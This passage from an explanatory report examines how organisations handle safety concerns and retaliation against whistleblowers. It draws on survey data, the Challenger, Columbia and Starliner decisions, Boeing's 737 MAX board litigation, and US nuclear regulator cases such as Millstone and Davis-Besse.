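Retaliation reports are another hint, since they typically accuse someone with power over the reporter. Organisations in NAVEX's data confirmed only 16% of them in 2025. The low rate could mean that investigators side with managers, or that motive is hard to prove because a manager can nearly always give another reason for a bad review or a lost project.

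The choice of investigator is a more obvious problem. Human resources usually investigated reports at 42 of the companies that ASIC questioned, the legal team at 23, and executives or directors at only three. Human resources and legal staff normally work under the chief executive, so someone else must investigate complaints about the chief executive if the investigation is to be independent.

Reports against senior executives have succeeded in some cases and failed badly in others. At the chemicals company Chemours, a hotline tip led to the departure of the chief executive and the finance chief, according to The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025). According to Audit Analytics, the medical company MiMedx sued two employees who had reported improper accounting, and a later investigation confirmed misconduct.

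### How common is retaliation?

Estimates of how many people suffer retaliation after reporting wrongdoing range from about a fifth to more than four-fifths, largely because researchers study different groups of people. The lower figures come from general surveys of employees, such as those the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American association, has run since 1994. *State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) explains that ECI measures retaliation as employees perceive it. In ECI's 2011 US survey, 65% of those who had witnessed wrongdoing reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation, according to a summary from the CFA Institute.

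The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's (ECI) 2023 survey covered more than 70,000 employees in 42 countries, according to Jaclyn Jaeger on the legal news site JD Supra. BriefGlance's *A Third of US Workers Fear Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct* says that 46% of the surveyed employees who reported misconduct experienced retaliation. This survey and the one that found a rate of 22% covered different populations, so the increase is not a trend. An earlier ECI release, *Global Workplace Survey*, gave rates from 29% in China to 74% in India and reported that the US rate had doubled. More recently, ECI (2025) found that US employees perceived less retaliation than in 2020, but that those who saw misconduct were also less likely to report it.

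*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the fraud to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

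These numbers are serious, but they come from a narrow sample. In 45% of the employee cases the whistleblower did not come forward by name, so the 82% covers only about 20 people. Dyck and colleagues also drew their cases from shareholder lawsuits, so every fraud in the study had become public. The sample excludes any fraud that a company quietly stopped after an employee reported it. An employee who warned management in vain before a newspaper broke the story does not count as the person who exposed the fraud. The study therefore can't show how often internal reports succeed, but it does show that employees see things that auditors and regulators miss.

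The famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample fall between these extremes. Selection alone can produce such differences, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 people report something at work and 50 of them suffer retaliation. If 60% of those 50 call an advice line and 2% of the other 950 do, the line gets 30 callers who suffered retaliation and 19 who didn't. The retaliation rate is then 61% among callers, compared with 5% among everyone who reported.

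The British advice-line data could be distorted in the same way. The notes record a response from management to the first attempt in 331 of the 868 cases. Management retaliated in 93% of those 331 cases, and dismissed the caller in 29%. If the other callers met no retaliation, the shares of all 868 cases are about 35% and 11%. Neither set of figures is a good estimate for everyone who reports a concern, because people who have no trouble rarely call an advice line.

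Fear distorts the data in the other direction. In the 2011 survey, 46% of the witnesses who stayed silent, or about one in six of all witnesses, cited fear of retaliation. If they judged their own situations correctly, those who reported had less to fear, and their experience understates the risk for everyone else. More recently, in Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, 33% said that fear of the consequences would prevent them from reporting problems at work. The firm represents employees in such cases and, like NAVEX, has a stake in the subject.

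Companies' own records probably miss most retaliation. Retaliation complaints made up a median of 3.08% of reports in 2024, according to JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*. If even a fifth of reporters feel punished, most of them evidently don't report it to the same hotline. Boards should not take much comfort from a low number of retaliation complaints, and NAVEX warns them against doing so.

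### The 90% figure

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, cites research by Kohn and others that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. It warns AI staff that raising concerns internally "may actually increase" their risk of retaliation.

The statistic can't support the warning, because nearly everyone reports internally first. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 reporters start inside the organisation and 30 go straight outside, as in the Australian surveys, and that 10% of the first group and 30% of the second suffer retaliation. Internal reporters would then account for 97 of the 106 cases, or 92%, even though the risk of retaliation was three times as high for those who went outside.

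More generally, let s be the share of retaliation cases that involve internal reporters, and p the share of all reporters who are internal. The risk for an internal reporter relative to an external one is

[s / (1 − s)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)].

With s at 90%, the relative risk depends entirely on p, the share of reporters who are internal. If p is 97%, internal reporters face a little over a quarter of the risk that external reporters face. If p is 90%, the risks are equal. If p is 80%, roughly the share of internal attempts in the British data, internal reporters face more than twice the risk. The result also depends on how "internal" is defined, because someone who tries a manager first and a regulator later could go in either group. Court cases also leave out people who suffered retaliation but never sued.

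If anything, direct comparisons link external whistleblowing to more retaliation than internal reporting. Vandekerckhove and Phillips report this finding from a 2005 meta-analysis by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran. But it doesn't prove that going outside provokes the retaliation. Many people go to a regulator only after their employer has ignored or punished them, so some of the retaliation may have come before the external report.

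The British data fit that explanation. Where the notes mention management's response, dismissal followed 29% of first attempts, 37% of second and 44% of third. This rise may also be partly due to selection, because people whose first report succeeds don't need to make another. A fair comparison would follow similar people with similar concerns from their first report onwards, whatever happened next.

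AIWI advises seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. This advice doesn't depend on the 90% figure, because a given researcher may have little legal protection whichever reporting route is safer on average, and it is better to find that out before emailing the compliance office.

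## What happened in aviation and spaceflight?

Public inquiries into air and space disasters have traced individual warnings from the engineers who raised them to the managers who stopped them, which can't be done with hotline statistics. Aviation also has some of the busiest safety reporting systems in any industry. These systems handle mistakes well, but the major disputes between engineers and executives happened almost entirely outside them.

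### Reporting a mistake

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew narrowly escaped an accident on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. United shared the lesson only within the company. In December, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board. The following year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a confidential reporting programme. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA then asked NASA to run it because pilots were unlikely to trust an agency that could punish them.

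The Aviation Safety Reporting System received 106,087 reports in 2023 and has received more than two million since 1976, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. People who break a flying rule and report it within ten days avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA may still record the violation. The immunity covers only inadvertent violations and excludes crimes, accidents, a lack of competence, and anyone with another violation in the previous five years.

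Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then remove everything that identifies the reporter and destroy the original. If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA alerts whoever has the power to fix it, but can't order them to. It has issued about one alert for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports is a poor guide to how common a problem is, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution with statistics based on it.

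Airlines run a parallel system under rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020). A committee with one member each from management, the employees' group and the FAA reviews every report and tries to reach a consensus. The FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts, and the airline can't use the report to discipline them. The committee excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations, crime, drug or alcohol abuse, and falsification. It can require a pilot to retrain, but it can only recommend changes to the airline's procedures. If the airline declines, the programme's manager records the refusal and the reason.

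These rules suit a pilot who has misread a chart. He wants to avoid a penalty and has no dispute with anyone, and the fix may be as simple as a clearer chart. An engineer who thinks a launch is too dangerous needs someone who can overrule her managers before it happens. Immunity from FAA penalties doesn't help her because she has broken no rule, and anonymity does little once her managers know that she objects.

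### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to delay the launch of Challenger, scheduled for the next day. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

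NASA's booster managers challenged the recommendation sharply, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's team left the conference call to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections, but a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to recommend the launch, and the engineers had no vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so another manager signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

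The engineers' evidence had a real weakness. The coldest flight had damaged the O-rings badly, but a flight at 75°F had also damaged them, so temperature didn't seem to explain everything. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the earlier flights, including those with no damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300:

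(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033.

An independent analyst could have done this calculation in an evening with records that NASA and Thiokol already had. Instead, the managers treated the gap in the engineers' argument as a reason to launch. Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

The objections also stopped too low in the hierarchy. The NASA official who gave final approval for the launch didn't know that Thiokol had first recommended against it, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that he and his colleagues would have launched if they had known all the facts. After McDonald and Boisjoly testified, Thiokol took away much of their work. It restored McDonald's position after members of Congress objected, but Boisjoly never went back to his old career.

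### Columbia and the right to dissent

In January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Engineers couldn't tell how bad the damage was, and they made three separate requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which the military might have been able to take. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked whether anyone had a mandatory need for the pictures. She didn't hear of one, so she cancelled the request to the military. The engineers assessing the damage had sent their requests through other managers and never put their case to her directly. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email warning of grave hazards but didn't send it because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads.

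The engineers could not get the pictures without evidence of serious damage, which they needed the pictures to find. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The accident board concluded that a rescue might have been possible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, with funding from headquarters and no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, who can take a dispute up their own chain of command. Staff who disagree with a decision can accept it, carry on after recording their disagreement, or lodge a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides present the facts and their positions to the next level of management, and the dispute can go as high as the head of the agency. As in the nuclear regulator's procedure, staff can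 dissent without alleging misconduct.

### Starliner

NASA faced a similar decision in the summer of 2024. Boeing's Starliner capsule was carrying its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station when five of its thrusters failed and it temporarily lost full control. It docked after the crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters. NASA could then bring the astronauts home in Starliner or keep them on the station for months until a SpaceX capsule could collect them.

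Boeing publicly declared its confidence in Starliner, but weeks of tests left NASA's engineers unsure how much use the thrusters could take before failing again. On 24 August, NASA decided to send Starliner home without a crew. Officials described the decision as unanimous, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024). During the descent, a thruster of a different type failed in the crew module. NASA's investigators later concluded that any crew on board would have died if that thruster's only backup had also failed.

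The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, praised how NASA had reached this decision. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) found that the technical authorities had an appropriate voice and that NASA had demanded proof that the return was safe. But after 66 interviews, investigators in an inquiry NASA released in February 2026 reported that some staff felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, and that the optimism of forceful people at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme had discouraged dissent. One interviewee compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill", according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Another said there was no clear path for resolving conflicts between the teams, according to Roulette's Reuters report (2026). Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures led to 2024 Boeing Starliner astronaut stranding* adds that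 staff outside Boeing and the crew programme felt particularly excluded.

The two accounts may differ partly because the panel followed the process through formal reviews and briefings, while the investigators interviewed everyone from line engineers to senior managers. The panel also became more critical later. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former shuttle commander, said that Boeing and the crew programme had signalled that the astronauts would probably return on Starliner, while other parts of NASA disagreed. He thought NASA should have ruled out Starliner unless engineers learned how to prevent further failures (Clark, 2025, *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*).

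The formal dissent process did little to settle this question. During the summer, officials explained that nobody had dissented because NASA had not yet made a decision. But staff were already arguing over which side had to prove its case, and by the time NASA made a decision that could be appealed, the cautious side had won. The opposite decision would have tested the process much more.

NASA's decision to launch the crew at all is more worrying. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA accepted the risk without fixing the underlying overheating. Officials were reluctant to challenge Boeing because NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts and they worried that Boeing might leave the programme. In *Message from Jared Isaacman*, a letter to staff, the NASA administrator wrote that staff believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner flew,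 and that NASA had never understood the capsule well enough to certify it with confidence (Isaacman, 2026). He has reason to be hard on his predecessors, and his past ties to SpaceX worried some lawmakers, but the investigators finished their report before he took office.

After the flight, NASA failed to declare a mishap, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation. A declaration would have put NASA's safety office in charge of the investigation. Instead, the crew programme at first investigated itself. NASA commissioned an independent investigation in February 2025 and a year later classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The safety panel has recommended that NASA make such declarations mandatory when an event affects crew or spacecraft safety, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit, safety panel says*.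 As of September 2026, astronauts were not due to fly on Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

### Boeing's factory and its board

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at Boeing's 737 MAX factory near Seattle. In June 2018, he warned the head of the 737 programme by email that exhausted workers and schedule pressure were creating safety risks, and recommended stopping the production line. By his account, when he said in a meeting that the military would stop work over less, the programme's head replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Pierson retired that August. On 29 October, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive in December and to the board in February 2019, but production continued. On 10 March, an Ethiopian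 Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Pierson also took his concerns to federal regulators, and testified to Congress in December 2019.

Pierson's case is less clear than Challenger. Investigators traced both crashes mainly to flight-control software that pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading, not to the factory conditions he had described. Boeing denied any link between those conditions and the crashes, but Pierson thinks production problems may have contributed to the faulty readings. Stopping the production line would not have corrected the software, although an inquiry prompted by his warnings might have looked more widely.

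Boeing's stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. Delaware lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company. Directors must try in good faith to have a system that alerts them to critical risks, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Honest incompetence isn't enough for a breach, so the claim is very hard to win. But in a 2019 case about contaminated ice cream, Delaware's highest court allowed a claim to go ahead because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight in Wake of Boeing Crashes* explains that the courts call such a risk "mission critical".

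In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed most of the claims against Boeing's directors to proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The stockholders, who had obtained internal records, alleged that before the first crash, of a Lion Air plane, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and the board had no regular process for discussing it. They also alleged that executives reported to the board when they chose to and mostly passed on good news, and that the company had no mechanism for bringing employees' safety complaints to the directors. After the crash, they alleged, the board treated it mainly as a public relations problem and ignored it as a warning about the aircraft. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains that the claim survived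 on two grounds, the board's lack of a system for overseeing safety and its failure to heed the warning.

Zurn also found it reasonable to infer that evidence in the directors' favour did not exist if it was missing from the company's records, according to Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021). This gives boards a good reason to put safety on the agenda and keep minutes. But at this stage the judge had to assume the stockholders' allegations were true, and the parties settled before a trial could test them. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes, although the officers had known far more about the aircraft than the directors did.

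The Caremark duty would help most with warnings that never reach the board. If Boeing's directors had heard Pierson's concerns in June 2018, looked into them and decided in good faith to keep the factory running, the business judgment rule would probably have protected them.

### The settlement and the fear of retaliation

The directors agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, which their insurers paid to Boeing, according to ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 Max Settlement*. Because insurers paid, the settlement probably gave the directors little personal incentive to change. It also required Boeing to add a director with aviation, engineering or safety experience, have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and keep the roles of chief executive and board chair separate.

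Boeing also had to create a five-year ombudsperson programme for staff with safety concerns. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* quotes a court filing that describes the ombudsperson as a "neutral third party" for those who fear retaliation. The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit* explains that the programme covers complaints from the Boeing engineers who do some certification work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays their salaries while they do this work.

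But the ombudsperson reports to Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by the stockholders' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser. This arrangement helps an engineer in a dispute with a production manager, because the ombudsperson is outside the production hierarchy. If the dispute is with the chief executive or the safety officer, the complaint has to go through someone who works below the people it is about. A direct line to a committee of independent directors would have avoided this problem.

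In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA found a "disconnect" on safety between Boeing's senior management and the rest of its workforce. It also found staff who feared retaliation for raising concerns (Koenig, 2024, *Boeing safety 'disconnect' ripped in scathing report*). The panel credited Boeing with reorganising the engineers who act for the FAA so that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with them, but managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. By the time of the panel's report, nearly five years after the second crash, Boeing had introduced new reporting channels and a board committee on safety.

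The fear had some basis. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressured one of these engineers to approve a 737 MAX in order to meet the delivery schedule, even though the engineer had judged that the plane did not comply with standards.

### Conditions for a warning to get through

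These cases are famous mostly because people died, so they can't show how often escalation works, and hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The cautious side won only in the decision not to bring the crew home on Starliner. It had several advantages there, and it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

One was an acceptable alternative. The station could house the astronauts for months, another capsule was available, and the mission had already met the goals that required a crew on board. By contrast, Thiokol's engineers could offer NASA only a delay, and Pierson was asking Boeing to stop earning money from its most important product. An AI company can nearly always delay a release, but the delay will look much more damaging if the company has already promised customers a date. Staff therefore have a better chance of being heeded if they can raise a concern before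 the company makes that commitment.

NASA also had time to collect evidence, and its senior officials wanted it. Columbia's engineers asked only for pictures. A safety team that can order a few more days of testing on its own authority may never need the power to stop a launch, because the results may settle the dispute. The company should decide beforehand what happens if the results are unclear. Otherwise, an unfinished test may count in favour of launching, much as the missing data did for Challenger.

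Challenger's engineers had no direct way to raise their objections with the official who approved the launch. A rule that every unresolved safety objection goes to the final decision-maker, in the objector's own words, would have put theirs before that official. In nuclear power, staff can also take safety objections to an outside regulator.

Independent reviewers also need their own information. NASA had technical authorities outside the crew programme when it launched Starliner, but it had left so much of the development to Boeing that it lacked the knowledge to challenge the company's case. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, NASA had formal authority over the launch but little real authority.

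## What happened in nuclear power?

US nuclear plants, like many large companies, have internal channels for safety concerns. When those channels fail, workers can turn to an outside regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC licenses and inspects commercial reactors, looks into workers' complaints and can keep a reactor shut. In the 1990s it used that last power to make one company deal with its employees' concerns. A few years later, it let another plant keep running with serious hidden corrosion in its reactor.

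### A plant worker's options

A worker who finds a leaking valve would normally enter it in the plant's corrective action programme, a system for reporting problems with equipment and procedures. If a manager dismisses the problem, the worker can go to the employee concerns programme, which operates outside the normal management chain. An executive of the utility Dominion Energy said in The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021) that every nuclear plant has such a programme.

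The worker can also report directly to the NRC, including to a resident inspector, an NRC employee stationed at the plant. The NRC calls such a report an allegation, which its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 defines as a claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in something the agency regulates. A worker can therefore argue that a safety measure is inadequate without accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

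The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants every plant to have a "safety conscious work environment", in which staff feel free to raise concerns and managers review them promptly and report back. It adopted this policy in 1996, after criticism of how it handled retaliation led it to set up a review team. However, the NRC describes such an environment as "expected, although not required by regulation".

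Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act (U.S. Code, *Employee protection*) forbids employers to retaliate against workers who raise concerns by dismissing them or changing their pay or conditions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own ban, 10 CFR 50.7 (*Employee protection*, 2011), which covers licence holders, licence applicants and their contractors. Workers who have told only their employer are also protected, a position the NRC took in a 1986 letter to Duke Power (NRC, *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations*).

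Parallel rules in the Code of Federal Regulations cover other nuclear businesses. The rule for transporting radioactive material forbids employment contracts and settlements that would discourage a worker from giving the NRC information. The rule for uranium enrichment lets the NRC fine a company that retaliates, or suspend or revoke the certificate it needs to operate. But a worker who has raised a concern can still lose her job for legitimate reasons, so most cases depend on the employer's motive.

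### Millstone

An employee of Northeast Utilities, whose subsidiary ran the three Millstone reactors in Connecticut, tried most of these routes in turn. According to a document from the NRC's files, which omits his name, he wrote to an executive that he was not satisfied with the company's response to his concerns about spent fuel and might take "definitive action, possibly with the NRC". A company task force was looking into the matter, but he later wrote to the executive again to complain that it was not addressing his concerns and to say that he would pursue them elsewhere. He then took them to the company's Nuclear Safety Concerns Program and to the NRC.

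In January 1996, the company's own reviewers concluded that its internal programme had been and still was ineffective, much as earlier reviewers had found since 1991. Managers tended to punish people who raised concerns, had trouble admitting mistakes and often left known problems unfixed. Top executives had never properly supported the programme. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) reports these findings along with the agency's own. Millstone's workers were sending the NRC an average of 42 allegations a year, which the agency's reviewers took as evidence that the internal channels didn't work.

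The board's nuclear committee set up a team to evaluate the nuclear programme in May 1996, five years after the first of those critical reviews. Another team reported in July that top management had not led effectively. The NRC had also been slow. It had confirmed many of the employees' concerns and cited the company for violations, but the company still handled concerns ineffectively.

On 24 October 1996, with all three reactors shut, the NRC ordered the company to fix its treatment of employee concerns before restarting any of them. The company had to write a plan and hire an outside organisation, approved by the NRC, to oversee it. The organisation's staff must not have worked on the activities they were overseeing. They had free access to the site and could investigate alleged harassment, and they also surveyed employees. At least every three months, they sent their findings to the NRC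 and the company at the same time, so executives could not soften a report before the regulator saw it. The company had to respond to every recommendation.

The company hired Little Harbor Consultants. From May 1997, the consultants, the company and the NRC held about a dozen public meetings near the plant, according to an NRC briefing. In May 1998 the commissioners agreed that the company had improved enough to support restarting Unit 3, provided the consultants stayed on, according to an NRC (1999) staff paper on closing the order. In January 1999 the staff proposed ending the oversight. Commissioner Diaz agreed because the company had kept up the improvement for seven months with little involvement from the consultants (*Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*, 1999).

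Millstone is probably the best evidence that an outside body can repair an internal channel. The repair took more than two years, and by then the company had lost a great deal of income from its idle reactors. It also did not undo the harm to people who had already spoken up. The NRC's reviewers found that employees believed the managers responsible for retaliation had not been properly disciplined.

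### Davis-Besse

Cooling water in some reactors contains boric acid, which corrodes steel if it leaks. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s resident inspector at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was shown rust and boric acid on top of the reactor vessel. The plant restarted anyway. In August 2001 the NRC warned operators about cracks in the nozzles that pass through reactor vessel heads, according to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

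NRC staff wanted the nozzles inspected by 31 December 2001. They drafted an order to shut the plant by that date because its operator, FirstEnergy, had not given enough information to justify waiting longer. To comply, FirstEnergy would have had to show the NRC "reasonable assurance" about the nozzles. The agency dropped the order and let the plant run until 16 February 2002.

In early March, workers found a large cavity in the vessel head. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel, normally 165mm thick, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the reactor's contents, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, called the damage the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

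The trade magazine ENR reported that the NRC's Inspector General concluded staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The commissioners rejected this conclusion. Their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that one of the five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". Whatever the motive, the agency accepted the delay, although its staff had initially asked the company to prove that waiting was safe.

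The delay of about six weeks probably did little to enlarge the cavity, since the signs of leakage were almost two years old by then. There was a better opportunity to catch the problem in 2000, when an inspector on site had evidence of the leakage. A regulator can act as a backstop only if someone there recognises what a warning means. GAO reproduced the photograph, and the streaks of rust running down the vessel are hard to miss now that everyone knows about the damage beneath them.

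After the discovery, FirstEnergy could not restart the plant without the agency's approval, a condition that the NRC (2002) set out within a week.

### Watts Bar and the chilling effect letter

When the NRC finds that a group of workers is afraid to raise concerns, it can send the company a chilling effect letter, which asks for corrective action. It sent one to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, in March 2016. The NRC (2016) announced that some operators at TVA's Watts Bar plant may not have felt free to raise concerns, and that people outside the control room may have improperly influenced the operators' decisions.

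TVA was then preparing to start the plant's second reactor. A TVA vice president conceded that some workers may have felt intimidated or believed that production came before safety, according to Electricity Forum's *TVA will outline changes made to limit chilling environment*. TVA responded with meetings, surveys and messages to staff.

These did not work quickly. Nearly 13 months after the letter, TVA's inspector general found that the plant still lacked a proper safety culture, according to *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017). TVA was still briefing the NRC on its progress in November 2017, according to *NRC Sets Nov. 2 Meeting on Watts Bar Work Environment* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2017).

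The NRC also moved towards enforcement. Its inspectors identified an apparent violation, lasting from November 2014 to August 2016, that involved a plant procedure. Yet the same team judged that the plant's audits and self-assessments adequately supported nuclear safety (NRC, 2017). Audits can evidently look satisfactory at a plant where operators have been afraid to speak.

The latest such letter went to the Palisades plant in Michigan on 13 October 2026, while its owner, Holtec, was preparing to restart the reactor. Most staff felt free to raise concerns, but inspectors found a chilled environment in the supply chain and quality assurance departments. Fear in quality assurance is particularly worrying because its staff are supposed to find other people's mistakes. Managers had already seen signs of the problem in the plant's own reporting programmes, but their response had not worked, according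 to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026).

The NRC asked Holtec to have independent specialists evaluate the work environment and to submit a plan for the evaluation within 30 days. The NRC found no violations, pointed to other safeguards such as independent checks of work, and said the problem would not affect the planned restart. *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (Combs, 2026) reported that work towards the restart continued. At Millstone, where the fear was far more widespread and had lasted for years, the NRC had required a better work environment before the plant could restart.

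### What the NRC's figures show

The NRC received 261 allegations about reactors, other nuclear businesses and their suppliers in 2024, compared with 268 in 2023. It substantiated 18% of the reactor allegations, and an average of 22% over five years. That is less than half the rate at the median company in NAVEX's data, but the NRC rarely sees the easy cases that managers have already fixed.

Discrimination, the NRC's term for retaliation, was the most common single subject. To get an investigation, a worker must give facts suggesting that she raised a concern, that her employer acted against her, that those responsible knew about the concern, and that the concern was at least part of their reason for acting. In 2024, 41% of reactor workers' claims met this standard. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had substantiated none of the 2024 claims. Most of the claims that met the standard were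 still open, and about a fifth had ended because the worker withdrew.

Some of the people who withdraw may have settled or found new jobs, and others may have lost hope. The NRC also offers mediation before it investigates. It made 18 offers in 2024, and eight led to an agreement to mediate. About half of mediated cases have historically ended in a settlement. A settlement may help the worker, but it produces no finding on whether retaliation took place.

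The number of allegations is useful even when few are substantiated, because a sudden rise at one plant can reveal that staff there are afraid to raise concerns internally. At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, allegations from people on site rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024, when the median plant had three. Inspectors interviewed 12 people from four departments in June 2024 and found that they felt free to raise concerns. But a separate team spoke to about 75 people in the operations department and found that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. A plant-wide average could easily have hidden this problem in a single department.

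The NRC sent no chilling effect letters in 2024, even though it had confirmed the problem at Saint Lucie. It inspected the plant repeatedly instead, and by March 2025 inspectors found no new problems. Allegations about the plant from all outside sources fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. The drop could also mean that workers had given up, but the follow-up interviews make improvement the more likely explanation. At Palisades, allegations rose from three in 2024 to eight in 2025, and there were six in the first half of 2026.

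### Dissent inside the regulator

Employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagree with the agency's safety judgements can use its differing professional opinion process, which gives them an independent panel and an appeal. The process dates from about 1976, according to an NRC history. Many employees have doubted that they could use it safely.

In 2000, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found that disputes had dragged on for years and that staff strongly believed filing one would harm their careers. The NRC (2014) was pleased with the feedback from 12 employees who had used the process, but also saw a need to address "real and perceived negative consequences". It had surveyed only current employees, so the feedback excluded anyone who had left over a dispute.

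A later internal NRC study of reprisals drew on a 2015 staff survey. In that survey, 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone in the past year who had met a negative reaction after expressing a differing view. These figures come from *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety and often criticizes the NRC.

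Utility Dive reported that everyone who answered a 2016 survey of people who had used the process felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. The group warned that "everyone" might have been one person. The NRC (2018) withheld the response figures because so few people were involved that readers might have identified them. Nobody can reliably measure the career effects from so few formal disputes, and a single bad story may influence colleagues more than any statistic.

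The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* also reports surveys finding that only 15% of staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through the process. Some of the rest may prefer to talk to a manager. But in 2019, more than 40 years after the process began, the NRC was still considering how its own staff should report retaliation for raising safety concerns.

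The March 2026 changes dealt mainly with delay. The NRC now assigns people to work on a dispute full time, checks whether it has already settled the same question, and ranks each dispute by its importance to safety. In two trials, the companion process for draft positions took an average of 7.5 business days, down from 59, according to Nuclear News. A dissenter whose case is resolved that quickly has a much better chance of influencing a decision. The ranking is riskier, because the dispute is often about how much the issue matters for safety. If an official ranks it low at the start, the dissenter may lose before an expert looks at the evidence.

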